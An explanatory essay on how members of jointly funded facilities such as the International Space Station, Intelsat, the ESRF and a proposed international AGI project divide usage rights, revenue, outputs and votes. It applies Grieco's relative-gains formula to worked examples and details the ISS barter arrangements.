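# Dividing usage rights and outputs of jointly funded facilities among members

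## What a shared facility produces and who has a claim to it

A jointly funded facility is an installation or service that several states pay for and use together, usually because it costs more than any one of them wants to spend alone. Examples include satellite networks, space stations and large research instruments. A member state may contribute money, or it may contribute in kind by providing equipment, services, staff or a site. The members have to negotiate who may use the facility, who gets its results, who keeps any money it earns and who decides when they disagree.

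### The facilities

The International Space Station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit with a permanent crew. The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states run it under a 1998 treaty, the *Agreement Among the Government of Canada, Governments of Member States* (Parliament of Canada's text). Each partner builds, owns and pays for its own parts and bears a share of the common operating costs of the whole station. In return, the partners get room for experiments, electric power, astronauts' working hours and whatever their researchers discover.

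Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Until Intelsat was privatised in 2001, its members put in capital and paid for the service they used, and they received satellite links, a return on their capital and free access to its inventions and technical data.

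Two large, neighbouring science facilities in Grenoble, France, both produce beam time, meaning hours at an instrument, and through it data and publications. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) sends electrons round a ring 844 metres in circumference to produce X-rays far brighter than a hospital's, according to LEAPS's *ESRF*. ESRF's *Members and associates* lists 19 partner nations that support it. The Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) does similar work with beams of neutrons. It began in 1967 as a French and German project with the status of a "service institute", in the words of ILL's *Overview*, meaning that it runs instruments for visiting scientists. Britain joined later, and ILL counts ten further countries that help fund it for the benefit of their own researchers.

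A joint AI project would be a similar kind of facility. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a project that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Its aim is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would finance very large training runs (the computing jobs that produce a model), hire one or more companies to do the development, and spread the data centres over the founding states. The paper presents the plan as work in progress, with many specifics likely to be wrong, but it is concrete enough to show that members would have to divide computing time, trained models, profit and control.

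### Four things to divide

Capacity, revenue, non-rival outputs and votes each need their own rule, because the same percentage doesn't work equally well for all of them. Suppose a small member receives a tenth of everything. It can use a tenth of the operating hours or the income. But a tenth of a dataset is usually of little use, and withholding the rest leaves no more for the other members. A tenth of the votes may give the member no influence if one partner holds more than half.

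Capacity is the part of a facility's output that users consume, such as crew hours, satellite circuits, beam time and computing time. An hour that an astronaut spends on a Japanese experiment cannot also go to a Canadian one. Demand can far exceed supply. ESRF's *Highlights 2021* (2021) records requests for 27,371 shifts of beam time, and users received only part of that. Unused capacity, such as an idle hour of beam or computing time, cannot be saved for next year. A good rule therefore has to keep capacity from going unused as well as divide it.

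Even so, members need not ration everything physical. The agencies that run the space station listed the resources that experiments consume: power, crew time, cooling, data handling, servicing by robot and spacewalks. Under NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1998), the partners at first allocated only power and crew time. They left the rest open to all and asked a joint panel to update the list with experience. That is a sensible default for any drafter, because every allocated resource must be metered, and an abundant resource does not justify the effort.

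A non-rival output is a result that one member can use without leaving less for the others, such as data, an invention or a copy of a trained model. A rule for sharing these outputs has to settle who may see them, how soon, for what purposes, and who may pass them on. The space station partners separated these questions from ownership of the hardware. Under the treaty text from the Parliament of Canada, owning a module does not imply owning the data or materials produced by work inside it.

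Members may withhold such outputs even though sharing them has no direct cost. A company earns more from an invention while its competitors lack it, and a government may not want its partners to have a tool with military uses. Forethought identifies this as a weak point in the comparison between satellites and AGI, because AGI's military applications would matter more and the United States might therefore be less willing to share the technology.

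The weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that make it up, are non-rival, since anyone who holds them can copy them cheaply and run the model without the developer. Running the model, however, takes computing time, which is a form of capacity. If ten members all have the right to use a model through the project's data centres, they still have to queue for the machines. An agreement that grants only "access to the model" gives members permission to use it but does not settle how much computing time each one gets.

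Revenue is the easiest of the four to split, since members can divide money into any fraction and save it for later years. It can also make up for a small share of another output, as when a member that receives few hours accepts a larger payment instead. But the state that uses a facility most may not be the one that risked its capital on it, so use and investment need separate accounts, which Intelsat kept. In the Government of Malta's copy of Intelsat's Operating Agreement, which contains the financial rules, a member pays charges as a user and receives repayment and compensation for its capital as an investor. Every user paid the same charge for a given type of service, so a large investor got no discount on its circuits.

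Votes have a fixed total, so one member can gain weight only if another loses it. A member's power is also not proportional to its share of the votes. Under simple majority, 51 votes in a hundred decide everything, but under a two-thirds rule the other 49 can block a decision. Votes deserve more care than they get in most negotiations, because members use them to set charges, release results and amend the other rules. For this reason, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes leaving day-to-day decisions to the United States and giving the other countries real influence over a small number of important ones, including whether to release a model's weights.

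### Four grounds for a claim

An allocation formula sets each member's share according to contribution, use, need or merit. Any formula rests on some view of what entitles a member to a share, and members can appeal to four grounds for a claim.

A member can base its claim on what it contributed, how much it uses the facility, or how much it needs. On the space station, partners' rights of use come from the parts and services they provide. Intelsat set each member's ownership, called its investment share, according to its share of all traffic. Intersputnik, the rival network that the Soviet Union launched in 1971, allocated channels to members according to their needs, and its agreement allowed the organisation to lease any surplus to others (Gesetzblatt der DDR, *Gesetzblatt Teil I Nr. 9*, 1972). Unlike use, which a meter can record, need is something each member declares for itself.

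A member can also claim a share based on the quality of its projects. At the ILL, a scientific review committee chooses about 640 experiments a year, according to the profile *The Institut Laue-Langevin is an international research centre at the leading edge* (IYBSSD, 2022). Finally, a member can claim a share simply because it is a member. Under Intelsat's 1971 charter, every state had one vote in the Assembly of Parties regardless of its traffic (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). The ESRF has a weaker form of this idea, as its missions include providing value to all partner countries (slides by Daillant, 2025).

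These grounds conflict when members calculate their shares. For example, a hypothetical computing centre has 1,000 hours a week to divide. State A paid 60 million of the 100 million cost, B paid 30 million and C paid 10 million. B has the busiest users, and C has a small group of excellent researchers.

| Ground for the claim | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it paid | 600 hours | 300 hours | 100 hours |
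| How much it uses | 250 hours | 600 hours | 150 hours |
| How good its projects are | 300 hours | 250 hours | 450 hours |
| Equal standing | 333 hours | 333 hours | 333 hours |

A will argue for payment, B for use and C for merit, and each can do so in good faith. The equal split is everyone's second choice and so looks like the natural compromise, but under it A pays 180,000 for each weekly hour of entitlement and C only 30,000. A therefore has good reason to offer less when the centre needs replacing. A may also judge the split by relative gain, comparing what it gains with what its partners gain.

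Members can keep a formula but limit its results with a floor, the smallest share any member can hold, and a cap, the largest. If A, B and C divide the hours by payment with a floor of 200 and a cap of 500, A drops from 600 to 500, C rises from 100 to 200, and B keeps its 300. A's loss equals C's gain here, but the amounts usually will not match, so the agreement has to state who supplies the hours for a floor and who receives the hours above a cap. Intelsat's charter included both a floor and a cap. A member with no traffic still held a minimum investment share, and when a governor's votes on the board exceeded the cap, the excess was divided equally among the other governors.

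The basis for dividing shares also changes how members behave afterwards. If shares follow payment, members will overstate the value of their in-kind contributions. If shares follow use, members have a reason to increase their traffic, or to hold it down if a bigger share also means a bigger bill. If shares follow declared need, members have a reason to exaggerate it. Merit is harder to manipulate, provided the reviewers are independent, but it can leave a state paying year after year for a facility that its scientists rarely get to use.

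### The order of decisions

The memorandum between NASA and ESA is a useful model for drafters because it addresses the questions in a workable order. Members tend to start by negotiating percentages, and end up arguing about shares of a quantity that nobody has yet defined.

1. Set aside what the facility needs for itself. On the space station, the power for housekeeping and the crew time for maintenance come off the top, and the partners divide only the remainder. If the invented computing centre runs for 1,250 hours a week and needs 250 for maintenance, security checks and testing, the members have 1,000 to share. The text should also name who fixes the reserve, since whoever controls it can shrink everybody's allocation without touching the formula. The same step applies to money: Intelsat's revenue went first to operating, maintenance and administrative costs.

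2. Value the contributions. Cash is simple, but most facilities also run on contributions in kind. The space station partners had to weigh laboratories against the systems that keep them working, and they gave NASA credit for managing the whole programme, which is no piece of hardware at all. Forethought's draft treaty likewise lets members contribute services or products, so someone would have to price chips, electricity and land against money. It is best to agree on the method before anyone has worked out the results, because afterwards each member will favour the method that flatters its own goods.

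3. Choose a formula for each output. The station has one set of rules for laboratory space and another for power and crew time. The measure needs as much attention as the ground. Intelsat's founders agreed to go by use, but before any satellite flew they had to estimate it from telephone traffic. As Forethought recounts, long-distance domestic calls counted too, and this raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

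4. Allow or forbid trading. The station partners may sell any part of their allocations or barter it, that is, exchange it for goods, services or other usage rights without paying money. ESA's *International Space Station legal framework* credits barter with a significant reduction in technical and financial risks. Trading also repairs some of the damage from a poor formula, since a member with hours it cannot fill can pass them to one that can. It sits badly with merit, though: if a committee awards time to the best experiment and the winner may sell it, the time ends up with the highest bidder. Where the output is sensitive, the other members will want a say over the buyer. The station's partners already have one over hardware, because no element may pass to an outside owner without their agreement.

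5. Fix how shares are revised. Payments, traffic and scientific strength all drift, and a split that was fair at signature can become a grievance ten years later. Intelsat recalculated its shares every year by rule. The station partners meet every three years to review their cooperation, but they can amend the treaty only by written agreement. The member states of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, approve a scale of contributions through its Council, which revised the method of calculation itself in December 2025. Intelsat's founders had also used revision to get a quick signature. In 1964 they accepted interim terms that favoured the United States in exchange for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent terms that took effect in 1973 gave the Americans considerably less control.

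## How to tell whether a split leaves a member behind

A member can profit from a joint facility and still refuse to sign or renew the agreement because its partners profit more. A drafter therefore has to look at each member's relative gain as well as its absolute gain. The absolute gain is what the member obtains through the project minus its going-alone value, which is what it could obtain without the project. If a state gains 6 while its partner gains 17.5, the state is richer but has lost 11.5 relative to its partner.

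### Grieco's formula

Scholars of international relations disagree about how much governments mind gaining less than their partners. Institutionalists, who expect international organisations to help states cooperate, assumed that each government cares mainly about its own gain. They see cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, because no world government enforces promises and each state fears that its partner will take the benefits without doing its part. Realists, who put security first, see unequal gains as another obstacle, because no world government protects states from attack and a partner that gains more today may use its advantage against the other later.

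The political scientist Joseph Grieco defended the realist position in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He described states as "defensive positionalists". According to Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Grieco meant that a state cares less about maximising its own gain than about keeping others from improving their position relative to its own. He put the idea into a formula:

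U = V − k(W − V)

V is the member's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the member's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is the value the member puts on the deal after accounting for that gap. If k is 0, the member considers only its own gain. If k is 1, each unit by which the partner's gain exceeds the member's cancels one unit of the member's own gain. The member accepts the deal when U is above zero and refuses it when U is below zero.

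For a member that gains less than its partner, U reaches zero when k equals V divided by (W − V). Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi (2001) derive this threshold in *L'orizzonte della cooperazione* for two states that get nothing extra if they don't cooperate. The threshold also sets a minimum ratio between the gains. A member with a k of 1 wants at least half of what its partner gains, and one with a k of 3 wants at least three quarters.

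The formula is less strict than Grieco's prose, in which he wrote that a state will decline to join if it believes its partners will gain more. Lieshout applied both rules to a state that expects 25 units while its partner expects 60. Under the prose rule, the state refuses. With a k of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, which is positive, so the state joins. Lieshout counted this as a flaw, because Grieco had introduced k to show how hard cooperation is. But the formula is more useful to a drafter, because members of a shared facility almost never gain exactly the same amount.

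Grieco held that k stays above zero even between allies. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi report that it rises as a relationship moves from a community of states that no longer expect to fight each other towards a state of war. The formula includes no method for measuring k, so the practical figure is the k at which a member would leave, which a drafter can calculate from the gains alone and compare across splits.

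A drafter should check that every member's own gain is positive before looking at any gaps, because the formula can give a positive score to a deal that harms everyone. If a state loses 2 while its partner loses 10, a k of 1 gives U = −2 + 8 = 6. Lieshout also objected that Grieco leaves out what happens if a state refuses. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. The going-alone value should therefore be a forecast of the member's position if it stays out, since its position today may be a poor guide.

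### Many partners, and the prospect of war

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, assumed for the sake of argument that states seek relative gains. He found that this concern hinders cooperation between two states, but that its effect shrinks when more states are involved.

Suppose, for example, that state X can make a deal that brings it 4 and brings Y 6, and that X has a k of 3. If X and Y are the only states, X gets U = 4 − 3 × 2 = −2 and refuses. If there are also eight other states that take no part in the deal, X still falls 2 behind Y but moves 4 ahead of each of the eight. The average gain of the nine other states is only 0.67, so X's U, measured against that average, is 14. Refusing is also riskier, because Y can make the deal with another state and leave X behind them both.

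This helps a joint project less than it might seem to, because only the states that a member regards as rivals count, however many others sign. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation where a few states are central. If three members are one another's main competitors, adding ten small associates will not make them worry less about one another's gains. Extra members also make it easier for each state to leave the work to the others, a point Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi take from the theory of collective action.

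Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced concern about relative gains to the constraints states face, not their preferences. A state that wants only its own prosperity may still watch its partner's gains if the partner could later turn an advantage into military force. The gap in gains matters a great deal when war is a real prospect, but states can concentrate on their own gains when something such as nuclear weapons has made war too destructive to be likely. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi add that Powell later went further, arguing that relative gains almost never matter because states generally spend only a fraction of their resources on their armed forces.

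Powell's argument suggests replacing k with an estimate that officials can discuss. Suppose A gains 6 and B gains 17.5, and A sees a one-in-ten chance that B will use its lead to inflict a loss of 40 on A. The expected loss is 4, so A still gains 2 and should join. If the chance is one in five, the expected loss is 8 and A should stay out. The percentages in the agreement are the same in both cases, but B could use its lead more easily in the second. A limit on military use, if the members can verify it, may therefore make a split acceptable that A would otherwise reject.

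In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued their argument over relative gains. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case, and that Powell's model, though constructive, overlooked other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. By then all three agreed that concern about relative gains varies with circumstances, but they disputed which circumstances matter. For advanced technology, one important circumstance is whether gains build on themselves. Repeated dealings normally encourage cooperation, because a state that cheats loses future benefits. But Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi note that if today's leader is more likely to win tomorrow, a long future gives a state more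 reason to worry about a small gap now.

### A test on trade rules

Snidal and Powell reasoned from models. Grieco also studied a case, the codes on non-tariff barriers (obstacles to trade other than customs duties) that governments agreed in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s. Grieco compared six codes that came into force at about the same time, each with the United States and the European Community as leading parties, and asked why some worked better than others between 1980 and 1987. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of anonymous study notes on the resulting book, summarises the findings.

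The codes on customs valuation and import licensing worked well, as did the rules on countervailing duties, which offset another country's subsidies. The codes on technical standards, dumping and government purchasing had middling results, and the rules on subsidies worked poorly. The two leading parties, the Community and the Americans, cooperated closely where the Community was satisfied with its share of the gains, but poorly on standards, purchasing and subsidies, where it expected the Americans to gain disproportionately.

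Institutionalist explanations fitted less well. The committees that met most often, on subsidies and purchasing, were the least effective, although frequent meetings should have helped. The purchasing code had only mixed success despite having the fewest members, which should have made agreement easier.

The government purchasing code is the strongest evidence for Grieco. The Community gained from it in absolute terms but still resisted extending it to state-owned enterprises, because the United States had fewer of them and would have received new export opportunities without opening as much in return. The subsidies code is weaker evidence because the Community expected American gains to come at its own direct expense, so a government that cared only about absolute gains would also have refused. Six codes are also a small sample, and it is hard to establish what a government believed about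 its partner's gains. The comparison makes it reasonable to expect worries about a partner's gains even between allies on non-military matters, but it does not provide a value of k for calculations.

### Three members and 110 to divide

Suppose members A, B and C supply 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the contributions to a new project. The figures that follow are yearly benefits after costs. Alone, A would obtain 60, B 10 and C 5, for a total of 75. Together they would obtain 110, a surplus of 35 over the sum of their going-alone values.

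If only two members worked together, A and B would obtain 90, A and C 75, and B and C 20. A drafter needs these figures because two members may do better without the third. The same figures are used to calculate the Shapley value, a formula that gives each member the average of what that member adds to the possible groups.

The table compares three ways to divide the 110. The number in brackets is the member's gain over its going-alone value, and the last column gives the lowest k at which any member would refuse.

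| Split | A | B | C | A's lead over B | A as a multiple of B | First refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 60 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 6.0 | |
| By contribution | 66 (+6) | 27.5 (+17.5) | 16.5 (+11.5) | 38.5 | 2.4 | A, at 0.52 |
| Equal shares of the surplus | 71.7 (+11.7) | 21.7 (+11.7) | 16.7 (+11.7) | 50 | 3.3 | none |
| In proportion to going-alone values | 88 (+28) | 14.7 (+4.7) | 7.3 (+2.3) | 73.3 | 6.0 | C, at 0.09 |

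Every member gains under every split, and no pair could obtain more by leaving. On absolute gains alone, all three splits pass.

A gains least from the split by contribution. It receives 60 per cent of the total because it supplies 60 per cent of the contributions, but it accounts for 80 per cent of what the members could obtain separately. Against B, its U is 6 − 11.5k, which turns negative once k exceeds about 0.52. Against C, U turns negative only once k exceeds 1.09, so B is the partner that A will complain about. A would need about 65 per cent of the total to gain as much as the others, and below 54.5 per cent it would lose outright.

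Lieshout's point about refusal changes these numbers. If A refuses to join, B and C can still obtain 20 together, which is 5 more than they would separately. If they divide the 5 equally, A gains nothing and ends up 2.5 behind B. A's U for staying out is then −2.5k, so it prefers to join until k reaches about 0.67 instead of 0.52. The effect is stronger for C under the proportional split. If A and B went ahead without C and shared their surplus of 20 equally, C would prefer to join until k reached 0.15 instead of 0.09. Small members often accept modest terms for this reason, though their acceptance doesn't mean they are content.

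### Gaps or ratios

When the members share the surplus equally, the gaps between them don't change. A stays 50 ahead of B, but goes from having six times as much as B to 3.3 times as much. Under the proportional split, A still has six times as much as B, but its lead grows from 50 to 73.3.

No division of a surplus can preserve both the gaps and the ratios between these members. To keep the gaps constant, every member must gain the same amount, g. A then has 60 + g and B has 10 + g. A still has six times as much as B only if 60 + g = 6(10 + g), which makes g zero. Both the gaps and the ratios can be preserved only if there is no surplus or the members start out equal. The conflict grows with the inequality between members, so it will be sharpest in a project with one dominant state.

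Grieco's formula compares gains by subtraction, so the equal split always passes, whatever k is. A leader who thinks in ratios would disagree. Under the equal split, A's share of the members' combined benefits drops from 80 per cent to 65, and its officials could correctly tell their government that the project had weakened the country's relative position. C could report just as correctly that the proportional split gave A twelve times as much as it gave C.

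Drafters therefore need to find out which comparison each member makes. A member's purpose is a clue. A ministry that worries about market share compares ratios, while a defence staff that asks how many more satellites a neighbour could put up compares gaps. Different parts of one government may also make different comparisons.

A very strong member may not mind either way. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi point out that a one-unit shift matters a great deal between states with two or three units each, but hardly at all when one leads by twenty. By that reasoning, A could accept even the split by contribution because it would still be far ahead of B, much as the United States stayed in Intelsat while its share fell. But relying on A's tolerance for decades is risky, because its turning point under that split is low, and A may reach it without any change in the agreement if it begins to feel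 threatened.

If members disagree about the comparison, they can mix the formulas. Averaging the equal and proportional splits gives A 79.8, B 18.2 and C 12. This preserves neither gaps nor ratios, but the ratio of A's amount to B's falls only to 4.4. C is the first member to refuse, at a k of 0.55 instead of 0.09.

### Compensation for a lopsided split

Members may have to accept an uneven result when its source can't be divided. For example, a site is in one country, and a contract to build the machine goes to one industry. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi argue that members seldom have to refuse such an arrangement, because the member that gains more can pay the one that gains less. As long as states care at least somewhat about their own gains, some division of the gains leaves both better off.

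Under the split by contribution, if A and B both have a k of 1, each wants at least half of what the other gains. B must then pay A at least 1.8 a year to keep A in the project but will refuse to pay more than 9.7, so the two have to bargain over a payment within that range. If both cared more about relative gains, the range would narrow towards 5.75, the payment that makes their gains equal. An acceptable deal would then be harder to find, but once the parties had found one, they would have less to bargain over.

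A linked project can also compensate a member that loses from an agreement. The member gains from a second agreement, and the two take effect together. European governments used direct payments when they set up a common monetary system around the German mark. According to Knowt's notes, Ireland and Italy received subsidies to join.

B has a strong incentive to promise compensation while it needs A's contribution, but much less incentive to pay once the facility is running. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi think this enforcement problem is probably the main reason such deals fail. If B pays everything in advance, A carries no risk, but B has to trust A to stay. A drafter can reduce both risks by having the facility deduct the payment from B's revenue each year, before B receives it, for as long as A keeps contributing.

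### What the calculation leaves out

All these results depend on going-alone values, which have to be estimated because nobody can observe what a member would have achieved without the project. Small errors in these estimates matter. If A could obtain 64 alone instead of 60, its gain under the split by contribution would fall from 6 to 2, and its turning point would drop from 0.52 to 0.13. A sensible drafter runs the test with a low and a high estimate for each member and distrusts a split that passes with only one of the estimates.

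Members also have reasons to misstate these values. Under the equal split, every extra unit that a member claims it could obtain alone raises its payment by about 0.67. Under the proportional split, the same false claim earns A only about 0.3 but C almost 1.4, so small members gain the most by exaggerating. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi note that negotiators who hide what they would accept can lose a deal that would have benefited everyone. They suggest that an impartial institution collect the information. For a joint facility, the members could commission an outside estimate before they choose a formula.

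Military use is harder to include because the formula measures all gains in the same units. Ten units of export income and ten units of surveillance capacity may be worth the same to the member that receives them, but the surveillance capacity worries its neighbours more. Listing outputs with military uses separately is safer than including them in a single total. Suspicion also creates expenses outside the project's accounts. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that are unsure of one another's territorial aims and arm themselves as a deterrent. This spending makes the status quo less attractive to each state, which gives the others more to fear. A split that sets off such a reaction could cost the members more than the surplus they were dividing.

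Pride has no unit of measurement. Lieshout observes that the theory leaves open whether states value weapons, wealth or prestige. Two members with identical gains may still quarrel over which of them hosts the headquarters or appoints the director. A drafter can't include pride in V or W with any confidence, but can list the honours the project creates and check whether one member receives them all.

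Finally, the calculation covers only the members. Suppose an outside rival, D, has 70. Without the project, A is 10 behind D, and with the split by contribution it is only 4 behind. If A fears D more than it fears B, it may sign even though B gains nearly three times as much. The common rival gives the members a reason to tolerate gaps among themselves, but it doesn't make them pay their share, because each still benefits if the others pay instead. And if D weakens, A will start to compare itself with B again, under percentages it accepted when it was more worried about D.

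## Fixed shares and barter on the International Space Station

The partners of the International Space Station divided it by contribution and set their shares as fixed percentages in their agreements, whereas Intelsat recalculated shares every year. The rules for Europe are in Articles 8.3 and 9 of the January 1998 *Memorandum of Understanding* between NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), which acts for all the participating European states. NASA signed a similar memorandum with each of the other three partners, Russia, Japan and Canada. Farand (1999) noted in *Legal Environment for the Exploitation of the International Space Station (ISS)* that a commitment ESA makes to Japan in its memorandum therefore has to pass through NASA, the only agency that signed all four memoranda.

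### From the whole station to one member's share

The partners set aside Russia's share before dividing the rest among the other four. Apart from some agreed exceptions, Russia keeps all the laboratory space in its own modules and all the power it generates. Once the station has a crew of seven, Russia also has the working time of three of them. Farand, who worked on legal affairs at ESA, saw a practical advantage in this because nobody had to argue about what the Russian modules were worth compared with the rest of the station, and the other four partners could keep the percentages they had already negotiated. Russia and the other partners settle accounts only for what one side provides to the other. A drafter can use the same arrangement for a member whose part of a facility could nearly run by itself, but it won't work where the members' equipment is mixed together.

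The other four partners set aside what the station needs for assembly, testing and maintenance, then divide the remainder. NASA gets 76.6 per cent, Japan 12.8, ESA 8.3 and Canada 2.3. Article 8.3 contains no calculation for these figures.

A small change in the set-aside has a proportionally larger effect on what the members receive. The plan was for NASA's solar arrays to supply an average of 75 kilowatts. Suppose housekeeping takes 45 kilowatts, leaving 30 to share, of which ESA gets 2.49. If housekeeping rises to 50 kilowatts, an increase of 11 per cent, ESA's power falls to about 2.08 kilowatts, a loss of 17 per cent, although its percentage share stays the same. A joint AI project would face the same problem if it reserved computing time for training its own models.

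The partners therefore promised to keep housekeeping demands low. A panel with one member from each agency draws up the operating plan every year by consensus. If the panel cannot agree, the question goes to a coordination board. If the board cannot agree either, its NASA chair may decide alone, though a partner can still ask for formal consultations. The board cannot change rights fixed by the memorandum, so NASA cannot use the chair to cut ESA's 8.3 per cent, but it does have a strong influence on how much there is to divide.

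Crew time is divided by the same percentages, but the initial arrangement was different. While the station had a crew of three, NASA and Russia were each to take half of the time left for research, until the other partners' rights began. With a crew of seven, the four partners outside the Russian segment share the time of four people.

The partners gave no reason in the memorandum for initially rationing only power and crew time. They probably chose these because nearly every experiment needs some of both, so they would run short first, whereas few experiments need a spacewalk or a robot arm. The shortages later changed. ESA's *ISS Community Briefing* (2025) lists the constraints on the agency's research as crew time, the number of astronauts who could serve as test subjects, cargo mass in both directions and temperature-controlled storage, but no longer includes power. Drafters who permanently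 fix the list of rationed resources will probably end up rationing the wrong ones.

Each year, every partner submits a plan for using its allocation five years later. If the plan stays within the partner's allocation and doesn't conflict technically or operationally with another partner's plan, approval is automatic, subject to a few provisions of the treaty. This protects the small members. Another partner can object to an experiment that interferes with its own, but it can't block one because it thinks the science is unimportant.

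### Laboratory space

A separate rule divides the room for experiments, because three of the four partners built laboratories and Canada did not. A partner that supplies a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for a portion that goes to the partners that supply power, servicing and other infrastructure. NASA's portion also compensates it for management. These shares cover only the use of the laboratories, and other rules govern inventions made there.

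| | Resources left after housekeeping | Common operating costs | NASA's laboratories | ESA's laboratory | Japan's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 76.6% | 76.6% | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | 12.8% | 0 | 0 | 51% |
| ESA | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0 | 51% | 0 |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

ESA has a much larger share of the laboratory space than of the power and crew time. Suppose, for simplicity, that NASA, ESA and Japan each provide 100 units of laboratory space. NASA then has 191.1 of the 300 units, ESA and Japan have 51 each and Canada has 6.9. ESA holds 17 per cent of the space but only 8.3 per cent of the power and crew time, while NASA holds 63.7 per cent of the space and 76.6 per cent of the power and crew time. For each unit of space, NASA has about two and a half times as much power and crew time as ESA. ESA could easily run out of crew time before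 it ran out of space, so it has good reason to trade space for crew time.

The reason for a share can matter later. On its page about the station's legal framework, ESA describes the 51 per cent as the result of a barter for transport on the American Space Shuttle. Under the memorandum, the other 49 per cent is compensation for infrastructure and management. The Shuttle stopped flying in 2011, but the infrastructure and management continued. A partner that believed it had given up laboratory space in exchange for Shuttle flights could have asked for the space back. Drafters should record what a concession is given in exchange for and whether it ends when the service does.

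### Common operating costs

Each partner pays to run the modules it supplied, and users pay to develop and launch their own experiments. The partners don't charge one another for what they spent developing the station. They share the cost of running the station as a whole, which includes the control centres, joint planning, and the launch of crews and their supplies. Russia bears the part that corresponds to its own modules. The other four split the rest in the same percentages they use to divide the station's resources, so ESA bears 8.3 per cent of the rest.

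This link makes it harder for a member to overstate its claim, because a member with a larger share of the resources pays more. It does not equalise benefits, since two partners that pay the same for an hour of crew time may get very different value from it.

Partners may cover their share of the common costs by providing services to the station. If the common costs come to 1,000 million in some year, ESA owes 83 million. If it provides staff and transport worth 60 million, it still owes 23 million, and nobody else takes over that debt unless they agree to. The partners also set a ceiling on the common costs, which the coordination board may revise, and report their forecasts and actual costs every year. If a partner doesn't do its part, the others meet to discuss it and may reduce its rights, but there is no automatic penalty.

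ESA's rights and its share of the common costs both begin only when its laboratory, Columbus, has passed its checks in orbit. This spares ESA from paying for a station it can't use, but doesn't compensate it for the money already spent on a laboratory waiting on the ground. ESA also depended on NASA to launch Columbus before its rights could begin. The memorandum scheduled the launch for October 2002, but by 1999 Farand expected the rights to start in 2004.

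ESA had already bartered for some access during the waiting period. According to ESA's account of its barter agreements, it agreed in March 1997 to supply NASA with a sealed glovebox for experiments, three deep-cold freezers, a pointing device and a database. In return, it got half the experiment space in one NASA rack for two years, room for a piece of European equipment for another two, half of an external site for three years, and two Shuttle flights for astronauts. A future agreement could make such a barter unnecessary by starting a member's rights when it delivers working hardware, or on a fixed date if its partners cause a delay.

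### How a barter works

The partners agreed to exchange as little money as possible. They may trade or sell their allocations among themselves, and they may also market them to outside users and keep the revenue. The parties to each deal set its terms, and the seller must still meet its own obligations. In a 2001 agreement, for example, Canada supplied equipment to shield ESA's fluid physics laboratory from vibration in exchange for 5 per cent of the laboratory's operating time. Canada had to provide the crew time and other resources for its experiments from its own 2.3 per cent share.

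A partner that wants to pay its share of the common costs in kind proposes goods or services, and NASA agrees to them after consulting the other partners. A written arrangement sets out what the partner will deliver, and the partner then receives credit against its share. NASA must consent at every stage, even if another partner would benefit more from the goods.

Barter needs no market price as long as each side can supply its goods for less than the other would have to spend to get them. Suppose ESA can build a module for 100 that would cost NASA 140, and NASA can provide a launch for 90 that would cost ESA 150 elsewhere. If they swap, each gains 50. If NASA then asks for changes to the module that cost ESA another 30, ESA's gain drops to 20 while NASA's is still at least 50. ESA is still better off than without the deal, but Grieco's formula subtracts a penalty for a partner's larger gain.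 By that formula, ESA would oppose the exchange if its sensitivity to the gap exceeded about 0.67.

Swapping like for like avoids most of this. The Russian space agency and NASA carry each other's crew members to the station, and their heads agreed in July 2026 to continue, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). A seat-for-seat trade is easy to value, even between governments that trust each other very little. However, most members of a shared facility join because they have different things to offer.

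### The Columbus launch

ESA had no rocket that could take its Columbus laboratory to the station, so in October 1997 NASA agreed to launch Columbus and its first experiments on the Shuttle. In return, ESA would deliver Nodes 2 and 3, which connect other parts of the station, along with freezers, refrigerators for the crew's food, spare parts and software support. The Italian Space Agency arranged the work on the nodes.

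The terms changed twice, both times because NASA changed its requirements. In August 2000 the two agencies amended the deal so that the nodes would take over functions from an American living module. In return, NASA agreed to buy the American equipment for Node 3, which ESA had been responsible for buying. This didn't cover the full cost of the changes, but ESA accepted the imbalance because it expected the equipment to cost much more than NASA had estimated and was glad to be rid of that risk. ESA and the Italian agency still had to increase the budget for the nodes.

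NASA then asked for further changes, and a second amendment followed in July 2002. NASA compensated ESA mainly by reducing the work ESA had to do. ESA had promised nine flight-ready refrigerators, a spare and training units, but now had to deliver only one test unit. To make up the remaining compensation, NASA gave ESA ten storage lockers, ten sets of drawers and a fixed credit towards astronaut training.

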